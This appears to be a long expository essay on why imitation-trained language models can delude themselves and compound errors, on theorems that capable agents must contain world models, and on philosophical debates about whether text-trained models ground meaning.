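Repeated choices can make the delusion stronger. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five slot-machine arms, in which the best arm paid out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert they modelled pulled the best arm 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. They ran the imitating model three times, for twenty rounds each, treating its past actions as evidence. In one run it pulled arm 3 nineteen times and won only five of the twenty rounds. It settled on a different wrong arm in another run and found the best arm in only one. When they treated its past actions as interventions, the model tried several arms in all three runs and ended up mostly pulling the best one.

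Six runs are only an illustration, but the game's numbers explain the result. The expert is six times as likely to pull a given arm if it is the best one. So when the model pulls arm 3 and counts its own pull as evidence, the odds that arm 3 is better than any particular rival rise by a factor of six. A losing pull should lower those odds, but only by a factor of three, so every losing pull on arm 3 doubles the odds in its favour.

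Language models face a version of this because their inputs and outputs are both text. People who write usually know things that the text doesn't state, such as what they intend or have just seen, so their words are evidence about those things in a way that a model's own words are not. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes a language model that produces text naming Maxwell as an author. At the next step this claim is part of the model's input, and the model may treat it as if it came from somebody who knew. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined conversation in which a fast-food chatbot says cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer corrects it twice, and each time it agrees that the menu is tacos and then goes back to cheeseburgers.

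### A remedy and its cost

As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose treating whatever the model generates as an intervention and whatever arrives from outside as ordinary evidence. When the model updates with Bayes' rule, it leaves out the probability that the expert would have made the same choice. It still learns from the results of the choice, such as a payout or a frog.

An ordinary sequence model can't leave out that factor, because it has learned to output final probabilities rather than the separate terms behind them. Ortega and colleagues therefore change the training. The model predicts what the expert would do and draws its own action from that prediction, and that action goes into the history. The expert then reveals what she would have done at that point, and the training loss depends on the probability the model gave to her action. The model is trained to predict observations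 in the usual way.

In the two-box game, the model therefore opens box 1 equally often whether or not the prize is there. Over many rounds, the prize is in box 1 half the times the model opens it, so the model learns the correct probability of 0.5.

The method needs an expert who knows the hidden facts and is available during training, so recordings alone are not enough. If the expert opened box 2 in a recorded game and the model chooses box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. The trainer can't switch to another recording in which the expert opened box 1, because the prize may have been somewhere else in that game. Ortega and colleagues stress that a larger collection of recordings would not solve this, and they leave it as an open problem.

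The delusion disappears if no unrecorded fact, called a hidden confounder, influences both the expert's choice and the outcome. In the game, the confounder is the location of the prize. If the records and the model's input both include the location, the model's choice gives it no new information, and treating the choice as evidence does no harm. Real requests often come close to this. For example, a user who asks for a translation supplies nearly everything a translator would need. The risk is greater when the request is vague and the model guesses the missing facts.

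Ortega and colleagues compare their remedy to the efference copy, which lets the brain discount sensations it caused. They add that a word the model generated and the same word from a user are best treated as different symbols. The turn labels in chat formats make something like this possible. But a label doesn't determine what the model infers from it, and in ordinary recorded dialogue every labelled speaker is a person with private knowledge, so the model needs further training to learn that its own turns are different.

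### How mistakes add up

A model can also go wrong even when no facts are hidden. Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a good driver, by predicting how she steers in each situation. This method is called behaviour cloning, and pretraining on text is a special case of it. The recordings show a car in the middle of its lane, so if the program steers slightly wrong, it reaches a position the good driver was never in, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

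Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the chance that the learner differs from the expert in a situation that the expert would meet, and let T be the number of steps. Each step has a chance ε of a first mistake, and in the worst case everything after that goes wrong too. If each bad step costs one point, the learner's total cost can exceed the expert's by up to

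T²ε.

With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the limit is 10 points, although the learner would make only 0.1 mistakes on average if someone put it back on the expert's path after every step.

The bound describes a worst case, but some problems come close to it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example with an exact formula for the number of mistakes. The formula matches a task in which a wrong output makes all later ones wrong until another mistake cancels it. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.01, a model given the correct previous output at each step makes one mistake on average, while the same model working from its own outputs makes about 29.

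Interaction gives a better bound. Ross and colleagues let the learner act, ask the expert what she would have done in each situation it reached, add her answers to the training data, and train again. They named the procedure DAgger, for Dataset Aggregation, and tried it on a racing game and on *Super Mario Bros.* Now ε is the error rate in situations that the learner itself brings about, and its extra cost is at most

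uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a driver can always get back into lane at a cost of 3 points, then u is 3, and 100 steps with an error rate of 0.001 cost at most 0.3 points. On a cliff road, u might be close to 100, which brings the limit back to about 10. Interaction helps here because a learner can practise recovering, so it helps little where nobody could recover.

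### LeCun's formula

Yann LeCun, who was then at Meta and New York University, made a well-known argument of this kind against language models. In the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, lets e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. For an answer of n tokens,

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If the error rate e is 0.01 and the answer is n = 100 tokens long, the chance that it is correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For 1,000 tokens, it is about 1 in 23,000. Halving the error rate only doubles the length an answer can have with the same chance of being correct. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

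The algebra is right. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves the same formula for steps of reasoning and states its assumptions, which are that each step fails independently with the same probability and that the answer is correct only if every step is. Whether real systems meet these assumptions is an empirical matter, as Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in an interview the same year, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

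A model's errors are not independent, but the dependence doesn't always help the model. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) measured accuracy on repetitive tasks with definite answers. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect for short sequences, then collapsed around a certain length. It fell faster than LeCun's formula would predict because earlier steps raised the error rate of later ones.

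In ordinary text, however, the risk of error varies greatly between tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) estimates that roughly 5 to 10 per cent of tokens depend on distant context, and argues that the rest become easier to predict as a text goes on. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes separate error rates for a few key tokens and for the many easy ones. Suppose an answer of 100 tokens has 5 key tokens with an error rate of 0.02 and 95 easy ones with a rate of 0.0001. The answer is then correct about 90 per cent of the time. An answer ten times as long with only 15 key tokens is correct about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if all 1,000 tokens had the average error rate of the shorter answer. This weakens LeCun's conclusion but does not overturn it, since a single error still makes the answer wrong and the chance of a correct answer still falls with length.

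The assumption that errors are fatal matters more. LeCun builds it into his definition of e by counting a token as an error only if no correct answer can follow it. That makes sense for a multiple-choice answer, which the model can't take back. But when a model reasons at length before answering, hardly any token is an error in this sense, because the model can write that the last step was wrong and redo it. A commenter on the forum post *contra lecun on autoregressive llms are doomed* makes the same point about models that reason in an "inner monologue". An error rate based on visible mistakes is therefore the wrong value for e.

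A model can stay on track much more often if it can correct its mistakes. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step. Without correction, the probability that it is still on track after 100 steps is about 37 per cent. If it also has a 20 per cent chance of correcting a mistake at each step after going wrong, then in the long run it is wrong 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20) of the time, or about 5 per cent. The probability that it is on track is then about 95 per cent after 100 steps, and the same after 10,000. Even with a 5 per cent chance of correction at each step, it is on track about 83 per cent of the time in the long run.

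These repair rates are invented. A model that can't detect its own mistakes has a rate near zero, but a high rate is plausible when the model gets outside feedback, as when a coding agent runs its tests. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), a theoretical paper, studies how quality falls with length but assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That assumption doesn't hold for an agent that can go back and rewrite a faulty line.

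LeCun's proposed redesign uses a world model to predict the results of different series of actions, then picks the series with the best predicted result. It would apply the model repeatedly, each time to the model's last prediction, so its errors could compound too. Engineers normally deal with this by having the system carry out only the first part of a plan, observe the result and plan again. A language model used as an agent can do the same.

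### When length stops mattering

Later theory questions whether imitation suffers from length as much as the early bounds suggested. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, the loss used in pretraining. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that the learner's expected shortfall in total reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

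8R × ln(2K/δ) / m.

R is the largest total reward available in an episode, K is the number of candidate policies (rules for choosing actions) the learner selects from, and m is the number of demonstrations. The number of steps does not appear in the bound, so with a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the shortfall is at most 1.4 per cent of R for episodes of any length.

The proof compares the learner and the expert over whole episodes instead of single steps. They behave identically until they first disagree, so they meet the same situations up to that point. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same on the expert's path as on the learner's, and the learner can lose at most R by disagreeing. If that chance does not grow with the length of the episode, errors must either become rarer per step in longer episodes or be concentrated in a few episodes. LeCun's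 formula assumes that errors are independent and occur at a fixed rate, so it fits neither pattern.

This result also depends on three conditions. The learner must use the same weights at every step, as a language model does. The total reward must not grow with the length of the episode, since otherwise the shortfall can grow in proportion to that length. The expert's policy must be among those the learner can choose from. When an expert varies her actions, learning is slower, but the guarantee still does not depend on episode length if the total reward is bounded.

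In experiments by Foster and colleagues, the shortfall grew with length in a simple language task, where a network had to close a series of brackets in the right order, but not for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game. Foster and colleagues attribute the growth to the expert, which needs a more complicated policy for longer bracket sequences.

The condition that the learner can represent the expert is the hardest to meet. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when no candidate model matches the source exactly, which they consider likely when a limited model is trained on all the text on the internet. They proved that next-token training can then do worse than the best available candidate by a factor that grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. No training objective that adds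 up losses token by token can remove this factor. Another method avoids it in principle but is impractical to compute.

LeCun was right that errors can compound in next-token prediction, but they need not compound exponentially, and a redesign is not the only remedy. How much they compound depends on how well the model fits its source and whether it can recover from errors, and both can improve. Ortega and colleagues note that self-delusion, by contrast, persists no matter how expressive the model is or how much data it gets, as long as the expert knew something that is missing from the records.

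### Training on one's own mistakes

On-policy training addresses compounding error directly. Text written by people contains few examples of a particular model making its typical mistakes and then correcting them. A model that practises on coding tasks produces such examples itself, because some of its attempts go wrong, fail a test and then recover. Reinforcement learning makes the successful attempts more likely, including the steps that corrected a mistake. However, a reward for the whole attempt also reinforces the original mistake. This should even out over many attempts if those without the mistake succeed more often.

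On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek uses, is closer to DAgger, because the teacher model corrects the student model at every token of the student's own output.

Reinforcement learning can also reduce self-delusion. Suppose the model in the two-box game may change its choice after the glimpse. It wins 30 per cent of the time if it sticks with box 1 after "not here", and 70 per cent if it switches. Reward would teach it to switch without an expert or anyone marking its choices as interventions, though what it learns may not carry over to tasks unlike those in training. Distillation is less certain to help, because a teacher that is itself a language model may treat the student's guess as if it came from an informed writer, and pass the delusion on.

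A learner that acts can also find things that no expert's record contains. Foster and colleagues constructed a problem in which one situation reveals which policy the expert is following. The expert never enters that situation, so a learner that relies on her demonstrations doesn't find out about it, while one that deliberately enters it can identify the policy very quickly. The researchers call their examples somewhat contrived, but the reason behind this one is ordinary. Someone who has just filled a mug doesn't need to look inside it, so a record of her actions won't show that looking is useful to a person who doesn't know whether it's full.

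## Proofs that a capable agent must have a world model

Theorists have also started by assuming that an agent performs well, then worked out what information it must contain. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent that keeps looking at its surroundings can act intelligently without an internal copy of them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can't hold for an agent that reaches a wide enough range of multi-step goals, because its choices encode how its environment works.

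The good regulator theorem of 1970 is often cited for the same conclusion. Richens and colleagues point out that it only shows, under strong assumptions, that the best controller follows a fixed rule, which could be to take the same action in every situation.

### Goals, depth and regret

The 2025 theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. When it takes an action, the environment moves to a new state with a fixed probability, and the full set of these transition probabilities is the world model. In the café example, one of them is the 40 per cent chance that a full cup spills when a waiter carries it with one hand.

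A simple goal is a state to reach or an action to take, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined into a sequence, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is its depth. They can also be combined as alternatives, where achieving any one is enough. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault.

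Regret is how far an agent falls short of the best possible performance. The theorem measures it with a failure rate, δ. If the best possible agent would reach a goal with probability P, this agent must reach it with probability at least (1 − δ)P. For example, if δ = 0.2 and the best agent reaches a goal 60 per cent of the time, this agent must reach it at least 48 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes this bound for every goal up to a certain depth, but the proof uses only a small subset of those goals.

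### Finding the switch

Suppose an observer wants to find out how often a robot waiter spills a full cup when carrying it with one hand. She can give the robot goals and watch its first move, but she can't look inside it.

She asks the robot to carry a full cup one-handed ten times and gives it two ways to succeed. It can turn left first and then spill at most k cups, or turn right first and then spill more than k. The goal specifies how the robot carries the cups, so it can improve its chances only by picking the more likely alternative. Brooks's argument fails here because the robot has to pick before the first carry, when looking at the world can't yet help.

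With a spill rate of 40 per cent, the probabilities are as follows.

| k | At most k spills | More than k spills | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.83 | Right |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.37 | Left |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.17 | Left |

The observer starts with k = 0 and raises it until the robot switches from right to left. A perfect robot switches at 4, so she estimates the spill rate as 4 out of 10, or 0.4. The method works for other spill rates because the robot switches at the median number of spills, which is always close to the average.

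A less competent robot may switch at a different point. With δ = 0.2, it can choose the less likely alternative only if that alternative is at least 0.8 times as likely as the other. Neither 0.38 against 0.62 nor 0.37 against 0.63 is close enough, so the robot still has to switch at 4. With δ = 0.5, both pairs are close enough. The robot can then switch at 3, 4 or 5, and the estimate can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5.

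This goal has a depth of 21, with one sub-goal for the first move and two for each carry. The observer can recover the whole model by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome.

### How accurate the model must be

For a transition with probability p and goals of depth up to n, Richens and colleagues proved that the error of the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

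For the spill rate of 0.4, this gives the following limits.

| Greatest depth | Perfect agent (δ = 0) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 (10 carries) | 0.155 | 0.219 | 0.490 |
| 201 (100 carries) | 0.049 | 0.069 | 0.155 |
| 2,001 (1,000 carries) | 0.015 | 0.022 | 0.049 |

Greater depth can make up for poor performance. A robot that succeeds a tenth as often as the best possible robot at depth 2,001 gets the same guarantee as the best possible robot at depth 201.

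The guarantee is weak for rare events. Suppose a cup shatters once in a thousand carries. In 100 carries there is a 90 per cent chance that none will shatter, so a perfect robot bets that none will. It would make the same bet if the rate were anywhere from zero to about 0.7 per cent. An agent can therefore do well on these goals with a badly wrong estimate of how often a rare accident happens, and rare accidents are often what people most need it to get right.

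Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in simulated environments with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from recordings of random behaviour. All of them failed completely at some goals, so none strictly met the theorem's condition. Even so, with the procedure's depth setting at 100, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.16 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.03 for those trained on 10,000. Because these agents planned with an explicit model, the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model known to be there, but not how well it works on agents built without one.

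### Agents that plan one step ahead

The result doesn't hold for agents whose goals concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind need not encode any transition probabilities, and that no procedure could derive useful bounds on these probabilities from its choices.

Such an agent only has to know which action is best. In the café, carrying a cup with two hands is better than with one whether the cup is full or half-full, even though full and half-full cups spill at very different rates. You therefore can't work out the rates from the agent's choice. The proof uses an extreme case in which every action has the same effect, so any choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

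The theorem's result for one-step agents does not show that a next-token predictor lacks a world model. A one-step agent has goals that end at the next state, whereas a language model can write one token at a time in pursuit of a goal many steps away. Its loss also rewards accurate probabilities and not just the right choice, although these are probabilities of text.

### Random choices and hidden states

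The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions, but its result is weaker in several ways.

For the proof to cover an agent that chooses at random, the agent's failure rate must be below one half. Otherwise it could toss a coin between the two alternatives every time. That always gives at least half the best possible chance of success, but we could learn nothing about the spill rate from the agent's choices. The limit on the error is also looser for such an agent, rising from about 0.055 to 0.085 for 100 carries and δ = 0.2.

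The extension to hidden states is odder, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes defines the goals by the true states and sets no time limit, so after its first move the agent can wander at random until it happens to have carried enough cups, and it may reach the goal without ever knowing that it has. Cifuentes acknowledges that this is counterintuitive. If the goals referred to what the agent observes, an optimal agent might not need to know the true probabilities. The result might also be false if the agent were penalized for slowness.

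*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) handles hidden states by using bets on what the agent will observe after certain actions. An agent with low average regret on suitable bets must have a memory that distinguishes histories that require different predictions. But even perfect choices on even-money bets do not generally reveal the predicted probabilities. Recovering them requires bets with varying thresholds, much like raising k in the café example.

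Cifuentes also strengthened one part of the original theorem by using much simpler goals. The robot can choose between r spills in a row and s dry carries (carries without a spill) in a row. A perfect robot prefers one dry carry (probability 0.6) to one spill (0.4), but prefers one spill to two dry carries (0.36). Those two choices alone show that the spill rate is between 0.38 and 0.5.

### When the environment changes

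An earlier theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), concerns an agent that is told how someone has intervened in its environment. The agent makes a single decision, which does not affect the events it is about, as when a doctor judges how ill a patient is. Regret here is the expected value the agent loses compared with the best decision.

If an agent keeps its regret low across a large enough set of interventions, its decisions determine an approximate causal model. The model specifies which variables affect which, and how strongly, and can include variables the agent never observes. When regret is small, the model's error grows in proportion to the regret, and weak causal links may be missing. Richens and Everitt also proved that, conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

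The proof again uses the point where a decision switches. Suppose the robot can lay a cloth on the table before another waiter carries a full cup over it with one hand. Laying the cloth loses the robot 1 point, and a spill without it loses 4, so the cloth is worth laying if the chance of a spill is above 25 per cent. The observer tells the robot that the carry will go ahead normally with probability q, and that otherwise a lid will prevent any spill. If the spill rate for a normal carry is 0.4, the chance of a spill is 0.4q, and a perfect robot starts laying the cloth once q passes 0.625. The observer can then calculate the spill rate from the switching point, as 0.25 / 0.625 = 0.4.

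Richens and Everitt use the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all had a certain treatment. She can't experiment on them to relearn her job, so to keep making good judgements she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI that could adapt as well as she does would need a similar causal model.

The 2025 paper adds that adapting to a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. An agent can plan well from transition probabilities without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other, but it may need to know this if someone intervenes on one of them.

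### Whether a language model qualifies

None of these theorems depends on how the agent learned. The extraction worked on the simulated agents in the 2025 experiment, which learned passively. The same guarantee would apply to a robot and a language model that performed equally well on the same goals, so the theorems don't favor learning through a body or learning from text.

A pretrained language model is not an agent in the sense the proofs require, but it becomes one when a user gives it a goal and a harness turns its output into actions. Pretraining may already have given the model much of the information it needs about actions and their results, but Zhu cautions that pretraining doesn't guarantee this information is accurate.

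The environment must also meet the theorem's assumptions. A software sandbox that the harness can reset comes fairly close, but a kitchen does not, because broken cups stay broken and nobody sees the complete state. Success in one environment also doesn't show that an agent has a model of another. An agent that repairs programs well must encode something about programs, but not necessarily anything about kitchens.

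The hardest condition to meet is competence at all the goals in the set. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent that decides from the current state alone can't meet any such standard at every depth, because it will always fall short on some sufficiently deep goal. This doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem, which sets a maximum depth, and it doesn't strictly apply to a language model that remembers earlier steps. But it suggests looking for local competence instead.

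Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. In a maze with 625 states, they put a key and a door at transitions that passed their test, and a pen and paper at transitions that failed it. The agent reached the key and the door by nearly the best route, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. Their limit on the error is also tighter for certified transitions. In one comparison it is 0.67 per cent, while the original theorem gives 5.31 per cent. But the test requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, so researchers can use it to confirm that an agent is right about something they already know, but not to learn something new about the world.

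They also proved that if an agent performs badly, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour counts as competent. An observer who assumes the agent is competent without checking may therefore extract a model that doesn't match the world.

### Containing a model and using it

The conference proceedings list the 2025 paper as *General agents need world models*. "Contain" is more accurate than "need", because Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove a model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Few people would say that a lookup table understands cups, but one that listed the right first move for every goal would also satisfy the theorem. Its entries would switch from right to left at k = 4 and so encode the spill rate.

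The premise is also close to the conclusion. As Cifuentes observes, an agent facing these goals mainly needs the arithmetic to tell which alternative is more likely. Assuming that it chooses well therefore means assuming that it acts on roughly the right probabilities. The theorem still shows that a limited set of simple goals requires enough information, in principle, to plan for any other goal in the same environment.

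The theorem also doesn't show where in a network the information is. The information must be present somehow in the network's activations, since they determine its choices, but a probe (a simple classifier trained on those activations) may not be able to read it. Conversely, an agent that plans badly may have a good model that its choices don't reveal, and a probe might find it when the extraction procedure fails.

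How an agent learned does matter indirectly, through its data. Richens and Everitt note that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine, so it can't reliably adapt to changes that depend on that model. The two cafés with identical records are an example. The agent would need the result of a trial, either its own or one that somebody had written down. Richens and colleagues conclude that where no such data exist in advance, an agent will have to do some of its learning while in use. A language model with fixed weights can do this only through its context and notes.

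## Arguments about meaning without a body

In the proofs about capable agents, an observer works out a spill rate from a robot's first moves. The proofs don't establish whether anything inside the robot is about spills or whether only the observer interprets it as being about spills. Philosophers were arguing about this kind of question long before language models existed, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the field as deeply divided on whether such models understand what they read and write.

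Much of the argument goes back to John Searle, who in 1980 imagined himself answering Chinese messages by following rules about the shapes of the characters. His replies could pass for a native speaker's, although he knew no Chinese. He concluded that handling symbols by their shape is not enough to understand them.

### The dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked where the meaning of symbols could come from instead. Suppose you had to learn Chinese as your first language, and all you had was a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. You would look up one meaningless string and find more meaningless strings. His argument has two premises:

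1. A purely symbolic system handles its symbols only by their shape.
2. Defining a symbol by means of other symbols gives it no meaning unless some of those already have meaning.

Therefore, the symbols in such a system have no meaning of their own, only the meaning that people read into them.

Harnad held that the senses supply the missing connection between symbols and the things they refer to. A person learns to tell horses apart and to recognise the features that make something a horse, and the word "horse" becomes the name of what she recognises. If she learns "stripes" in the same way, she can understand "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes", and could identify the first zebra she sees. Harnad proposed a behavioural test of whether a system has this kind of grounding: whether it can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. He added that passing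 would not guarantee subjective meaning.

Harnad was writing about programs with explicit rules. He thought neural networks avoided the problem as long as they were not meant to be symbol systems, and he suggested using one to learn what horses look like. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) goes further and calls the problem ill-posed because it rests on a mistaken theory of the mind as a symbol system. But being a neural network is not enough for a language model to avoid the problem. Harnad wrote in a footnote that the learner would be no better off with the whole of Chinese literature than with the dictionary.

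Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, applied the argument to GPT-4. He and his co-workers had looked for the smallest set of words from which a reader could learn all the others in a dictionary by definition alone, and found that it contains about 1,000 words. Suppose a dictionary has only five entries. A zebra is a horse with stripes, a horse is a thing with hooves, a hoof is the foot of a horse, a stripe is a line, and a line is a stripe. Leaving aside the other words in the definitions, a reader who can recognise horses and stripes can work out the remaining three entries, and so can one who starts with hooves and lines. A reader who starts with none of the five can't learn any of them from the definitions. Harnad argues that GPT-4 is in that position. It can explain a word to people who already know such a set, but he holds that it gains no meaning from the explanation.

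The best reply is that what holds for a small dictionary may not hold for a large body of text. In the five-word dictionary, you can swap "horse" with "stripe" and "hoof" with "line" without changing the pattern of definitions, so you can't tell from the pattern which word is for an animal. Trillions of tokens contain far more relations and probably allow few such swaps, so there may be only one good way to pair the words with things.

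Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, collect evidence that this kind of matching works. Schnaus and colleagues paired the categories of a vision model with those of a separately trained language model by comparing how similar the items were to one another within each model. They used no labelled examples, and the resulting pairing classified 51.1 per cent of images correctly in a test with ten categories, where guessing would give 10 per cent. Aho and colleagues gave a program some words with matching pictures, then two new words and two new pictures. The program paired the new ones correctly about 80 per cent of the time when given 21 matched pairs and about 90 per cent when given 83, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

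Harnad could accept both results, since the programs had pictures as well as words, and a learner with text alone has nothing to match its pattern against. But the results suggest that even a little contact with things can help a lot, which matters for current models because developers also train them on images. Ramidi and Scharp caution that the shared pattern may come partly from the methods used to build the models, or from the fact that humans on Earth produced all the data.

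### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which replies tend to follow which messages. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in place of one of the islanders. Small talk goes well. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. Bender and Koller held that the octopus could not help, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are. Their general argument is this:

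1. Meaning is the relation between a form of words and what a speaker intends to communicate with it.
2. Text gives a learner the forms without the intentions.

Therefore, a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.

The bear example is the easier part to answer, because the octopus overheard only two people, whereas language models train on the writing of millions, some of whom describe bear attacks. Current chatbots give sensible advice about such attacks. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues more generally that large amounts of text somehow mirror the world, and concludes that language models already understand language in an elementary sense. Bender and Koller could reply that good advice is still form without meaning, so the chatbots' success refutes their prediction about the octopus but not their conclusion.

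The second premise is easier to challenge. Text contains a good deal of evidence about intentions, since people often write down what they wanted and whether they got it. Post-training adds more, because the model's reward may depend on whether its answer did what the person making the request wanted. This evidence is indirect, but children can't observe intentions directly either.

The first premise, which *Symbols and grounding in large language models* quotes in its discussion of text-only training, defines meaning in a way that depends on intentions. Harnad was concerned with how symbols connect to things. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that critics often treat these two objections as one. A model's word "bear" might be connected to bears even if the model never intends to tell anyone anything.

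### Meaning as a role

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models*, question whether meaning requires a connection to things in the world. On their view, a concept gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts. For example, you understand "checkmate" if you know how it relates to kings, attacks and legal moves, and no object needs to correspond to it. If this is right, we can't rule out meaning in a language model from its training data alone, and have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

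Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, grant that models have systematic relations of this kind. But they say that in people these relations rest on sensation and social practice, and that without such a basis they are only shadows of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill deny that meaning requires this basis, so Floridi, Jia and Tohmé need a further argument. Piantadosi and Hill's view also has a gap, because a word's role doesn't always determine what it refers to. "Horse" and "stripe", for example, play identical roles in the five-word dictionary.

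The two views may suit different words. Arbib and Cuccio (2026), in *The body in language, the language beyond the body*, argue that meaning depends on the body to different degrees. "Grasp" depends on it directly, and "justice" much less, because people need many stories and discussions to learn to use the word well. A role among other concepts could therefore account for nearly all of the meaning of "justice" but less of the meaning of "grasp". Arbib and Cuccio still think that children build the abstract words on the bodily ones, which is close to what Harnad says about the first thousand words.

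Chalmers (2023) argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that a being with no senses could in principle think, although there would be significant limits on what it could think. He concludes that language models' lack of senses does not show that they don't think, but he does not conclude that they do. The nearest real case is colour knowledge in people blind from birth, which psychologists can test directly.

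### Reference from training

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask Harnad's question about networks that compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. They find that researchers use "grounding" for five different connections.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | An internal state and the thing it is about | A state that stands for cups |
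| Sensorimotor | A word and perception or movement | The feel of a handle |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Cup" and "saucer" |
| Communicative | The people in a conversation | Agreeing which cup they mean |
| Epistemic | A claim and a store of facts | Checking a cup's price in a catalogue |

They argue that the first kind of grounding is the one that matters for Harnad's problem. A system could have it without sensorimotor grounding. A chatbot that looks up the prices of cups in a catalogue has epistemic grounding even if none of its states stand for cups.

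Their account of how a state comes to refer to something draws on a family of philosophical theories with two requirements. First, the state must carry information about the thing. Cups affect what people write, and their writing affects a model's weights, so a model's states can carry information about cups. But this can't be enough, because smoke carries information about fire and can't be mistaken about it. Second, the state must have a function, which it gets from its history. The standard example is a frog's brain response to small dark moving spots, which makes the frog shoot out its tongue. The response is about food because frogs that had it caught food and survived. Snapping at a pellet counts as a mistake only because the response has this function.

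Pretraining selects internal states because they help to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favors the kind they prefer. If the raters prefer true answers about Paris, training keeps some internal states because they match the facts, and a false answer fails by the standard of the training rather than just being an unlikely string of words. According to Floridi and colleagues, Coelho Mollo and Millière allow in a later version of their paper that pretraining alone may be enough in limited domains where researchers have found internal states that track the world.

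The argument's weak point is that raters can only reward what seems true to them, so a state might acquire the function of tracking their opinions rather than the facts. Training on programs with tests gives a stronger case, because test results depend on how a program behaves, not on how convincing it looks. But this training would secure reference only to programs and what they do, so a word like "cup" would have to get its reference from some other history.

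Coelho Mollo and Millière also conclude that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference. A model trained on pictures of cups receives data that cups helped to cause. But if it only learns to match pictures with captions, its states may have no function beyond that matching. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that a model with grounded states understands anything.

### Borrowed grounding

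Floridi and colleagues argue that language models circumvent Harnad's symbol grounding problem without solving it. In their view, people have already connected their words to the world by perceiving, acting, and holding one another responsible for what they say, and a language model works only with what those people wrote. They conclude that "inheritance is not possession", meaning that the model's success depends on connections that people made.

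They illustrate this with a diagram of two routes from a question to a claim about the world. On the human route, a person consults texts and interprets them, and a separate arrow represents her direct experience. The model's route has no arrow for experience. Its weights turn the prompt into a string of tokens, which a human reader then interprets.

The diagram shows the disagreement clearly but can't resolve it, because Floridi and colleagues assume that the arrow is missing. Their opponents would say that a connection through other people is still a connection. Someone who has never been to France can refer to Paris because she has read about it, and Floridi and colleagues accept that reading reliable documents gives people a causal link to the city. A similar chain leads from Paris through its visitors and their writing to a model's weights. Harnad could reply that the reader has seen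 other cities, or at least streets and buildings, and can build on those. That is a good reply for a model trained only on text, but a weaker one for a model also trained on photographs of streets.
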